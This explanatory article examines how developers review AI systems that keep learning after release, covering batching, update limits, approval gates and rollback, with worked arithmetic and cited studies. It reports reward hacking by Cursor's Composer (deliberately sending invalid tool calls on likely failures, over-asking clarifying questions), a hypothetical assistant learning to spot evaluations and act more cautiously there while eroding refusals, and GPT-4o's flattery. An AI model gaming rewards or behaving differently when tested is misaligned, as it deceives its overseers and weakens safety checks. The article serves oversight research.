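# Reviewing what an AI system learns after release: batching, update limits, approval and rollback

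## Learning after release, and why review can fall behind

Continual learning is learning that happens after an AI system's release and persists, either in the numbers that make up the model or in records the system keeps. Most large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, do little of it. Their developers train, test and release a fixed version, so the test results describe that version for as long as it stays in service. A system that keeps learning becomes different from the version its developers tested. Its skills are meant to change, but its values can change too, including how readily it refuses dangerous requests, how honestly it reports its mistakes and how much it flatters. Developers and researchers have proposed several procedures for keeping these changes slow enough for people to check.

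### Weights, rewards and memory

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After a long first round on general text, called pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Much of fine-tuning uses a reward signal, a number that scores an output, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a human rater, another model, a program that tests the code the model wrote, or what users do, such as keeping or deleting a suggested edit. Safety training works the same way. Developers reward the model for refusing to help with a weapon, for example, and the learned refusals are stored in the same weights as everything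 else.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state that a developer can restore. A memory store holds text or other records that an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) writes and then reads in later sessions. Writing to a memory store doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change how the agent behaves later, because the agent reads the new records.

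The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the four steps a model usually goes through: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing stops the weights from changing, so evaluators at the company or a government institute test the same model that users get. To improve the model, the company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it, and then replaces the old one. The model in use is never the one in training, so test results stay valid until the next release.

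Developers freeze models partly because a network that learns new tasks tends to lose old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason why current language models are largely static. The other reason is that updates have to be checked. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents whose weights stay fixed, points out that every weight update calls for a new round of evaluation and safety work, which many organisations cannot afford. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the main drawback of learning after release as "loss of certification", not computing time. A released model has a benchmark report, a review by people who attacked it to find its failures, integration tests, and increasingly a sign-off from outside. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the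 model once its weights change.

### CodeBot

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its makers trained it in January, so it has never seen a software library released in March, and it repeats the same mistake in a team's code even after a hundred corrections. Its users would like it to learn. In the continual-learning version of the example, CodeBot's weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

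Before release, evaluators found that CodeBot refused to write malware, gave limited help with known vulnerabilities and attached warnings to it, and wrote secure code by default. Six months later, it knows more about exploiting vulnerabilities than it did when tested, because security researchers have discussed them with it for legitimate reasons. Other users have pushed back on refusals, some saying they are security professionals and others just annoyed. Most of them were honest, so a system that learns from user satisfaction picks up that pushback usually comes from honest people, and it refuses less. CodeBot may also have learned to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and to behave more cautiously there than in ordinary work, in which case even a new test would give misleading results.

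This can happen without an attacker. The evaluators tested and reported on a model M, but users got M′, then M″, and so on as the model kept learning. A finding that CodeBot gives no meaningful help with biological weapons would have what the post calls a "half-life", becoming less reliable as the updates accumulated.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the best evidence behind it comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Stephanie Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training. It also cites a case where a small amount of web text was enough to turn OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a raw, pretrained model. The first example is closer to CodeBot because the people fine-tuning the model did not intend to weaken it, whereas the second change was deliberate.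 Neither involved live users, so we can only guess how fast refusals would erode in a real product.

Chan had two objections to testing more often, which seems the natural response: current evaluations cost too much to repeat continually, and a model that keeps meeting the same tests may adapt to them, particularly if the tests feed into what it learns from. A developer can reduce the second problem by running tests on a separate copy and keeping the test conversations out of the learning data. This requires a learning copy that takes in new learning and a serving copy that users talk to. Most procedures for slowing change begin with the same split. The cost objection has held up better. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan still described many evaluation and alignment methods as built for a single static model.

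### Bounded or unbounded, legible or opaque

Some kinds of learning are much easier to check than others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, draws two distinctions that help sort them.

Updates are bounded if they cannot move the system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint tested before release, and unbounded if they can. They are legible if a person can read what the system has learned, and opaque otherwise. Text memories tend to be legible and weight changes opaque, but researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes, and a memory store can hold patterns of internal activity instead of sentences. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

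Whether reviewers can read what a system learns is separate from whether there is a limit on how much it can learn. Suppose an agent adds to a notes file for months with no cap on its length. Reviewers can read any line but may never have time to read all of it. If a developer instead lets the weights change but stops the process at a fixed distance from the tested version, nobody can read what the model has learned, but the old test results are still some evidence about it because it cannot have changed much. When weights change without such a limit, reviewers can neither read what the model has learned nor use the old test results to judge it, and the LessWrong post rates every risk it discusses as much more severe in this case. The post says companies will probably not release such agents to the general public unless open-source rivals do so first or the capability gap grows too tempting.

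Legible changes are also easier to repair. A developer can delete a harmful document, but removing a harmful pattern from weights is "brain surgery" that nobody knows how to do reliably. For this reason, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term continual learning only for changes to weights, not memory. The LessWrong post includes both, and this broader sense is more useful for designing a review because a bad memory also does lasting damage. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own stored instructions, warns that a single faulty update can spread into many later decisions, well outside the situation that produced it. If many copies of an agent share one memory store, the fault affects all of them.

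### Safety training no longer comes last

Safety training can change what a model learned in pretraining, and if the developer freezes the model straight afterwards, no later learning can overwrite the result. The LessWrong post calls this the last-mover advantage.

Learning after release takes that advantage away. It works like another phase of training, but the objective is to do well at whatever job the system has been given. During fine-tuning, a company can choose its training tasks and remove the ones that reward bad conduct, but it can't choose the tasks that customers bring. The post compares this with people at work, where employees who bill by the hour can grow less honest about their hours and people in sales often get better at manipulation, though nobody set out to teach them that.

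*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds two less familiar ways that values might change. An agent that keeps running into conflicts between its goals may settle on a simpler principle that covers them all, and if it can save its conclusions, the principle stays. The philosopher and AI researcher Richard Ngo named this value systematization, and gave the example of a person who starts with common-sense morality and becomes a utilitarian. Values may also pass between copies of an agent through a shared memory, and values that include a wish for influence would spread best. Both are forecasts, and according to the post, several other researchers doubt that agents will reflect on their goals in this way. The main reason for review is a simpler route that doesn't depend on such reflection, which is training on tasks that reward the wrong thing.

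Learning after release weakens two existing safeguards as well as the last-mover advantage. Companies can filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data, but a system that keeps learning can acquire it after release, and a malicious user could supply it in pieces that each look harmless. Testing before release also becomes less reliable, because it is hard to imitate an agent with months of accumulated memory in a few days of laboratory testing.

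If a system can learn new skills after release, its developer can also continue safety training after release and correct a fault within days of seeing it in use. The post suggests a small amount of this training before each daily redeployment. According to the post, it is unclear whether methods that are good at adding skills are equally good at maintaining values.

### What learns after release in late 2026

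Few public products update their models' weights from live use. The clearest examples come from Cursor, the AI code editor. Cursor trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on users' reactions to its suggestions. It has reported that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the reactions for further training takes an hour and a half to two hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it, so the process is still train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, but the whole cycle can take only hours.

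More often, user data reaches the weights slowly, when developers train and release a new model. For example, Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on material that included trillions of tokens (word fragments) of Cursor data, some of it from users' interactions with their code and tools.

Learning through memory is far more common. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein, November 2026) reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes on its users' preferences and feedback. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, November 2026) describes a start-up selling software that studies a company's work and proposes new instructions, different tools or a different model for some step. The software explains each proposal, and a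 person must accept it before it takes effect.

### When change outruns review

The argument for slowing these systems down is short:

1. A system's values can change as a side effect of learning that was meant to improve its skills.
2. Checking a new version for such changes takes time.
3. If new versions go live faster than reviewers can check them, people are using a system that nobody has checked.
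4. A developer who wants to avoid this must slow the change or speed up the review.

Step 1 does not depend on continual learning. An ordinary update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Steps 2 and 3 are a matter of arithmetic, which an invented example illustrates.

In a made-up example, a coding assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a day. Every night its learning copy produces one candidate, which is a learned change or bundle of changes that the developer proposes for release but has not yet made live. A full review takes three days, and the reviewers handle one candidate at a time. They can keep pace only if a review takes no longer than the gap between candidates, and here it takes three times as long.

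Suppose the developer releases each daily candidate immediately and reviews it afterwards. The reviewers start on Monday's version on Monday morning and finish on Wednesday evening. By then there have been three million conversations, and Wednesday's version is live. Every version is replaced before its review ends, so no user ever talks to a version that has passed review. If the reviewers work through the candidates in order, they have finished ten after thirty days and are twenty behind. If they skip to the newest candidate each time, each verdict still comes two versions late.

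Hiring more reviewers can shorten the queue, but it doesn't make each review faster. Three teams working in parallel could clear one candidate a day, but each review would still take three days, and the developer would have to hold every candidate back until its verdict came in.

The argument also depends on review finding problems. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* gives some reason to doubt that it will. When its agents tested candidate updates before adopting them, the results agreed with later performance on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, which is little better than chance if the verdict is a plain yes or no. Those were automatic checks on task performance, not a three-day review of values, but a slow review with poor tests would delay updates with little benefit.

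Freezing a system after release would also keep learning from outpacing review, but *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn from rewards, argues that this is not a safe default. As the world changes, a frozen system either gets worse unnoticed or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This objection applies less to a delay of some days than to permanent freezing, though even a short delay prolongs a problem when the update awaiting approval is a fix.

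Four tools recur in the proposals for slowing change without stopping it:

- Batching means holding back several learned changes and reviewing and releasing them together, so that reviewers face fewer candidates.
- An update limit caps how far a release may move the model, either in one step or in total, as measured from a reference version that has had a full review.
- Approval means that a candidate takes effect only after it passes a gate, a set of checks that ends in someone's decision.
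- Rollback returns the serving copy to an earlier checkpoint when a fault comes to light after release.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* recommends similar measures for self-updating agents: independent tests, bounded edits, stored versions and rollback. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, combines gated releases with automatic criteria for rollback, and acknowledges that gating also delays useful improvements. It proposes setting the strictness of the gate by what the system can do, with tighter release rules for agents that control high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

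The hypothetical coding assistant will need batching before the other tools. Once its developer moves to weekly releases, reviewers will get seven nights of learning as one batch, and a three-day review will end four days before the next batch is due.

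## Holding learned changes back and releasing them in batches

Weekly releases give reviewers of the hypothetical coding assistant enough time, as long as nothing the assistant learns reaches users between releases. Its developer therefore lets the learning copy change every night but keeps the serving copy unchanged until a candidate has passed the gate.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives this rule as a formula. In simplified form, if z is the current state of the product and u is a candidate, the next state is Apply(z, u) when Gate(u) = 1, and z otherwise. Because the default is no change, users keep their current version when reviewers are late or can't agree.

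Self-improving systems usually choose their updates by how well they worked on recent tasks. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separate that choice from the decision to make an update permanent. They write that a locally successful update "has evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse".

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) measures the benefit of the separation in a simulation where a robot's skills kept changing and the researchers planted faults in some of the updates. One version of the system released every candidate skill, while another tested the candidate and the current skill on 30 fresh episodes each and released the candidate only if its average reward came within 10% of the current skill's. With this gate, deployed performance did not drop. Without it, the planted faults reduced reward by about 14.5%, and in eleven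 of twelve cases the system needed roughly one more round of training to recover. The faults were large enough to show in the reward, so a gate that tested reward was almost bound to catch them, but it would have missed a change in values that didn't affect reward.

A candidate version has to stay frozen during its review, or the verdict will apply to an earlier version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats each version that results from further adaptation as a new candidate, unless the developer has a separately justified procedure for learning during the trial.

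The learning copy can keep learning during the review, at some risk. In the invented example, it learns for three more nights while the reviewers work on a week's batch. If they reject the batch, the developer has to redo or abandon all ten nights of learning, because the last three built on the rejected version. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), about a small model that trains on problems it sets itself, has a strict rule for this, allowing only a candidate trained from the current release to replace it.

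### Every route to the user

A release gate can't stop changes that bypass it, so before batching anything, the developer has to list the ways learned changes can reach users and decide what to record about each.

| Route | What changes | What to log with the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's main weights | Starting checkpoint, conversations used, reward scores, training settings |
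| Add-on weights | A small extra set of numbers, often called an adapter, that the developer trains while the main weights stay fixed | The same, plus the main model and the customers it is for |
| Prompts and settings | Standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and defaults such as how long it reasons | Old and new versions, and the evidence behind the edit |
| Reward settings | The rules that turn users' behaviour into a score | Old and new rules, and the first training data scored under the new ones |
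| Memory store | The records that an agent keeps | The session that wrote each record, and who can read it |

The list is longer for agents. Chen and colleagues include tools, skills and workflows, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adds the documents that an agent searches. Reward settings are easy to forget because changing them doesn't immediately affect the serving copy, but they do affect what the learning copy learns next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists evaluation and feedback among the five places through which a self-improving system can keep or pass on a change that affects safety.

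Unreviewed changes can still reach users through a route the developer has listed if people can get around the check. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began giving answers about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. A person caused that change, but a system's edits to its own prompt would reach users by the same route.

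Companies that build on someone else's model also have to watch for changes made by the provider. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a provider can update a model's weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the interface customers connect to. The paper proposes that customers test each update against written rules for the model's behaviour and block any update that breaks them. This only works if the customer notices the update, so the tests also have to run on a schedule, even when the customer has changed nothing.

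### The record behind a candidate

When a fault appears weeks after a release, the search for its cause begins with the log. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying both the candidate and the version it would replace by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files. The release system in *The Frontier Must Grow* writes a record for each release that nobody can overwrite, with the parent version, the datasets, the training settings and the full results from the gate. Before release, it also checks that the server is running the candidate. The server must return the right fingerprint, and its answers must agree with the tested ones on at least 75% of up to eight tasks.

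Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* that companies record who approved each change, why, and how it affected the products built on the model. They examined more than twenty specialised industrial models in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and found that some parts of this practice were much more mature than others. Companies rarely combined these parts into an update process that others could reuse.

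In the invented example, keeping everything means storing seven million conversations for one weekly batch, many of them with personal details. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, an EU-hosted course text, points out that European data protection law does not allow an organisation to keep personal data longer than it needs to. A developer may therefore have to delete the conversations after a while and keep only counts, fingerprints and anonymised samples, which makes faults that take months to surface harder to trace.

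### When to close a batch

A developer can close a batch after a fixed time, after a fixed amount of data, or when some measurement passes a threshold.

A fixed release interval is the easiest to staff, because reviewers know when the next candidate is coming. It also needs no tuning. But the interval stays the same whatever has happened, so a quiet week produces a batch that is hardly worth reviewing, and the fix for a serious fault has to wait for the next batch.

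Closing a batch after a fixed amount of data gives every batch about the same amount of evidence, which helps when the training signal is noisy. But the reviewers' schedule then depends on how much people use the system. Suppose the invented developer closed a batch after every seven million conversations. If usage doubled, a batch would arrive every three and a half days, which is just enough time for the three-day review. If usage tripled, a batch would arrive every two and a third days, and unreviewed batches would pile up again.

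A trigger starts retraining in response to an event. *Modyn* (2023), a system for managing retraining, compares triggers on a dataset of dated school portraits. The researchers set the time and data-amount triggers using what they already knew about when the data changed. The trigger that compared new data with old needed no such knowledge, and it fired shortly before the model's performance fell on pictures from the 1970s. It still needs a threshold score, though, and one noisy reading can set it off. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a common precaution, which is to retrain only after the score has stayed above the threshold for three windows in a row. The researchers had to tune the threshold and the number of windows on trial runs to avoid a rule that always fired or never did.

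Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, put the choice to a test of 3,933 simulated runs. The models were simple classifiers working through a stream of examples, some synthetic and some from records of network intrusions and loan defaults. Each had a budget of five, ten or twenty retrainings. In the main comparison the model stayed frozen between retrainings, as a serving copy does. On the synthetic stream, the fixed schedule beat both kinds of trigger when the data changed suddenly or gradually:

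- After a sudden change, its accuracy was 8.6 percentage points higher than that of a trigger on rising errors, and 9.0 points higher than that of a statistical change detector.
- Under gradual change, the leads were 9.8 and 16.0 points.
- When the data switched back and forth, the error trigger came out 4.1 points ahead of the schedule, a difference that did not survive statistical correction.

The error trigger did worse because it used 66 to 77% of its retraining budget reacting to noise before the real change came. The statistical detector hardly reacted to gradual change. Dasari also found a queueing effect that closely resembles the review problem. No retraining could start while another was running, so when each took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, every other retraining was skipped and only about ten of the twenty budgeted took place.

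These were small linear models that were given the right answer immediately after each prediction, and Dasari measured accuracy, not values. Models that updated after every example did as well with no scheduled retraining as with any retraining policy. They reached about 77% accuracy on the synthetic data, against 66% for models that stayed frozen between retrainings on a fixed schedule. This is a drawback for batching, because holding changes back stops the serving copy from learning after every example.

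In most of this literature, "drift" means a change in the incoming data, which is a reason to release sooner. A developer worried about changes in the model's values needs a trigger that compares the learning copy with the reference version. If the values have changed, the trigger should close the batch so that people can review it before the learning copy continues. For the invented assistant, a weekly schedule with this kind of trigger seems the sensible choice, as long as the trigger never closes batches less than three days apart.

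### What batching does to the queue

Without batching, the hypothetical assistant's reviewers are twenty candidates behind after thirty nights, and the wait for review keeps growing. A single team reviewing candidates in order finishes the thirtieth on day 90, two months after it was produced.

With weekly batches and a three-day review, a change learned on the last night of the week waits three days for release. A change learned on the first night waits nine, because six days pass before the review starts. The average wait is six days. In general, if a batch holds B nights of changes and a review takes R days, the wait runs from R to R + B − 1 days and averages R + (B − 1)/2. Reviewers keep up as long as R is no greater than B.

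| Schedule (invented example) | Review days needed per week | Wait before release | Spare days per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly, one team | 21 | Grows without limit | None |
| Nightly, three teams | 21 | 3 days | None |
| Every three nights, one team | 7 | 3 to 5 days, average 4 | None |
| Weekly, one team | 3 | 3 to 9 days, average 6 | 4 |

Three teams could review every nightly candidate, which would halve the average wait but take seven times the work. A single team could review a batch every three nights, but it would never have a free day. The four spare days in the weekly schedule are useful because they leave time to fix a rejected batch and review it again before the next one arrives.

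All of this assumes that reviewing seven nights of learning takes no longer than reviewing one. That is reasonable when reviewers test the finished model, since the tests are the same however the model was produced. But when they read the changes themselves, as they might with prompt edits or memory records, seven nights could mean seven times the reading.

Batching helps much less when a developer has many copies that learn separately. Suppose the invented company gives each of its 500 business customers a copy that learns only from that customer. Releasing updates weekly would require 500 three-day reviews, or 1,500 review days, every week. That would take about 215 teams working seven days a week. A single team could review each copy only about once every four years.

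Chan says the seriousness of the problem depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute. That makes 10,080 updates a week for each company and about five million in all. Weekly batching would cut the five million to 500 but still leave the 1,500 review days. In her other scenario, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives, and no plausible number of reviewers could look at each one even once. Chan offered both scenarios as hypothetical and asked her audience whether they were realistic. Batching makes updates less frequent, but it doesn't reduce the number of models, and it makes each update larger.

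A company running hundreds of copies of a system would have to review the changes the copies share, sample the rest, or let each copy change only within a range that reviewers have approved in advance.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, from live use far more often than a weekly schedule would allow. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor's data systems turn those responses into reward scores. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from conversations with the current checkpoint. Cursor then adjusts all of the model's weights, runs the new version through its test suites, and deploys it if the tests show no significant regressions. Cursor could release fourteen versions in the three days that the reviewers in the invented example need for one candidate.

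The speed is partly a requirement of the training method, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain with a simple case. Suppose Cursor wants Tab, its autocomplete model, to show a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. That is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will learn to keep quiet the rest of the time. (The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.)

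To improve the model, Cursor estimates how a small change to the weights would alter the average reward. This estimate is only valid with on-policy data, meaning suggestions made by the model being changed. Once Cursor updates the weights, its existing data comes from the previous version, and the only way to get fresh data is to give the new version to users.

This fits badly with a weekly gate. In the invented example, the learning copy is three nights ahead of the serving copy after each release and ten nights ahead by the next, yet all its data comes from users talking to the serving copy. According to Jackson and colleagues, training Composer on such data would be harder and would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off inside training runs,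 where overlapping parts of the process saves time but leaves the model learning from outdated samples. A developer who wants weekly review therefore needs a training method that tolerates older data, or has to accept slower progress.

Cursor tested the results by comparing versions on live users of Composer 1.5. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

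It also found two ways Composer had learned to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately sending an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other fault was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Asking is often the right thing to do, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and without a fix the rate of editing would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. The reward settings belong on the list of routes because they caused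 both faults and Cursor fixed both by changing them.

### Review or regression testing?

Cursor's cycle has a gate that can reject a bad checkpoint. Whether that counts as review depends on what the gate checks. Zhang and colleagues divide the evaluation of a trained model into three parts. Capability validation tests whether the model has actually improved. Risk auditing checks for harm that capability scores can hide, such as unsafe behaviour or leaked data. Version acceptance is the decision, based on both, whether to keep the new model.

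Jackson and colleagues name one of their test suites, CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering. They mention no tests of honesty or refusals, and no person who approves a checkpoint. They describe regression testing, in which software checks that the new version does no worse than before on a known set of tasks. This is a quick, repeatable and reasonable way to check whether a coding tool still works, but it provides little evidence about whether the tool's values have changed.

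Jackson and colleagues respond that users who are trying to get work done will complain when a model cheats, whereas no one complains in a simulated test, so each attempt to game the reward in live use becomes a kind of bug report. They add that the reward has to capture what users really want.

The argument works well for broken tool calls, since the user and the developer both want the task done. It fails when the user wants something the developer should refuse. If the imaginary CodeBot began writing malware on request, the people asking for it would keep the code and send no dissatisfied messages, so two of the three measures that Cursor reported would improve while CodeBot refused fewer harmful requests.

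### What a large batch can hide

The more changes a batch contains, the harder it is to find which one caused a problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that this can be hard even with three changes. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes, none of them in the model's weights. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a caching bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short.

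The three changes had gone out separately and affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The caching bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the prompt line. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

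Releasing the three changes as one batch would at least have given all users the same version on the same day, but it would not have shown which change caused the fault. To find that out, a developer needs checkpoints from inside the batch. Suppose the invented developer saves one each night. Testing the midweek checkpoint shows whether the fault appeared before or after it, and three such tests are enough to narrow seven nights down to one. This takes a few hours with a quick test aimed at the known fault, but nine days if each test is a full three-day review, which is longer than the gap between releases.

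This kind of search assumes that a single night's data caused the fault. But Friday's data might cause a fault only in combination with something the model learned on Tuesday. The search would then identify Friday's data, which looks harmless on its own. Anthropic found that its prompt line did damage in combination with other prompt changes, and OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes caused the flattery in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that training data with little effect on its own can change a model's behaviour when harmless data is added, so checking each part of a batch separately can miss the effect of the whole batch.

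Reviewers therefore have to test the whole batch as users will get it, then remove parts to find the cause of any effect they see. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and keeps removing lines to measure what each one does. Deleting a line from a prompt takes seconds, but to leave one night out of a week's change to the weights, the developer has to train again on the other six. Trying every combination of seven nights would take more than a hundred training runs.

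An easier way to narrow the search is to release different kinds of change separately, with prompt edits one week and new weights the next. Each kind then goes out every two weeks, and the average wait in the invented example rises from 6 days to 9.5.

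## Limiting how far an update may move the model

A weekly batch can move the model further than a nightly update would, and an update limit caps that movement. Earlier test results remain useful only if the updated model is close to the version that reviewers tested. Closeness is hard to define because the size of a change in the weights does not reliably indicate how much the model's behavior will change.

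### What a limit can measure

At each training step, the algorithm calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the training error fastest. It then moves the weights slightly the opposite way to reduce the error. The size of the move depends on the size of the gradient and on a setting called the learning rate.

The simplest limit to enforce is a cap on the learning rate and the number of steps, because it doesn't require comparing any two models. But a few steps can still do a lot of damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data for fewer than 100 steps. Refusals of adversarial prompts fell sharply within the first five steps.

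A more direct method is to cap the distance between the old and new weights. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. It treats all weights as equally important, but some matter more to safety than others. Springer and colleagues cite a study in which altering a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

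The developer can instead compare what the two versions produce, usually by measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output probabilities. If the old version gives each possible answer x the probability P(x) and the new version gives it Q(x), the divergence is the sum over all answers of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two versions give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new version makes the old version's usual answers less likely.

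KL divergence doesn't depend on what the answers mean. Suppose the old version of the invented assistant complies with a request for malware 1% of the time and the new version complies 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10), or about 0.07. The divergence would also be about 0.07 if the old version began its replies equally often with "Sure" and "Certainly" and the new one split them 32 to 68. A developer who averages over all prompts could also miss the malware problem, because requests for malware are rare. Developers therefore need to choose the comparison prompts carefully and set a separate limit for the ones that matter most.

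A limit can also apply only to movement in directions tied to safety behaviour. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, use the Fisher information matrix to measure how sharply a model's training error responds to a change in each direction, and penalise movement more heavily in the sensitive ones. On Llama 3, a method built on this idea cut the loss of safety behaviour by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while maintaining performance on the new tasks. But it protects only the directions the developer has found, which can be the wrong ones. Das and colleagues calculated sensitivity from the error on the new task, then had to check separately that movement in those directions weakened refusals.

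### Why a limit per release is not enough

Suppose each release may move the model at most a distance c from the previous one. If n releases all move it the full distance in the same direction, it ends up n × c from where it started. If the directions are random, it ends up only about c × √n away. This is because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the steps add up. With c = 1 and a year of weekly releases (n = 52), the model ends up 52 from its starting point in the first case and about 7.2 in the second.

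Over a year of weekly updates, harmful drift is likely to be closer to 52 times the limit on a single update. If users of a hypothetical assistant push back on refusals every week, and the reward goes up when the assistant gives in, every batch moves the model in the same direction. Each release would stay within its limit, but by the end of the year the assistant could be far from the version that reviewers approved at the start.

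Springer and colleagues use a standard approximation in which KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the model has moved, as long as that distance is small. Ten equal steps in one direction would then produce about a hundred times the divergence of a single step, even though each release differs only slightly from the one before.

The remedy is a second limit on the total distance from the reference version. With weekly releases and limits of 1 per release and 10 in total, steady movement in one direction would reach the total limit in ten weeks, while random movement would take about a hundred. The total limit therefore catches persistent drift, the kind that most needs a person's attention, sooner than random drift.

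When a candidate goes over the total limit, the developer can shrink the change. If the candidate is 12 from the reference version and the limit is 10, multiplying every weight's change from the reference by 10/12 brings the candidate back to the limit. Reviewers then have to test the shrunken version, because it will not behave exactly like the original. The developer can also review the candidate against the old reference version and, if reviewers accept everything that has changed since then, make the candidate the new reference. Doing that every week would turn the total limit into a limit per release, so the hypothetical developer might reasonably keep one reference version for a quarter, or thirteen releases.

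This leaves open whether 10 is a safe distance or the limit should be 5 or 50. A small body of research shows how to calculate a safe distance from the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

### A region where every version passes

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, begin with a requirement that the current model already meets, such as 90% accuracy on some task. They then look for a region of weights around the current version in which every possible version meets it. Inside that region, the model can learn from any data by any training method, and the developer does not need to test the requirement again. The procedure has six steps:

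1. State the requirement as a score on test items whose average must stay within a threshold. A system that never changes would satisfy this, so the aim is to find the largest region possible.
2. Give each weight a range around its current value. Together the ranges form a box with one dimension for every weight.
3. Calculate the worst result that any version in the box could produce. If a weight can be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1 and its input is 3, the product is somewhere between 5.7 and 6.3. The method carries ranges like this through every layer of the network. For each test item it then gives the right answer its lowest possible score and every wrong answer its highest. If the right answer still wins, every version in the box gets that item right.
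4. Enlarge the box for as long as this worst-case accuracy meets the threshold.
5. During later learning, project every update back into the box. If training pushes a weight outside its range, set it to the nearest end of the range.
6. After the model learns another task, build a box for that task as well, and from then on stay in the overlap of all the boxes.

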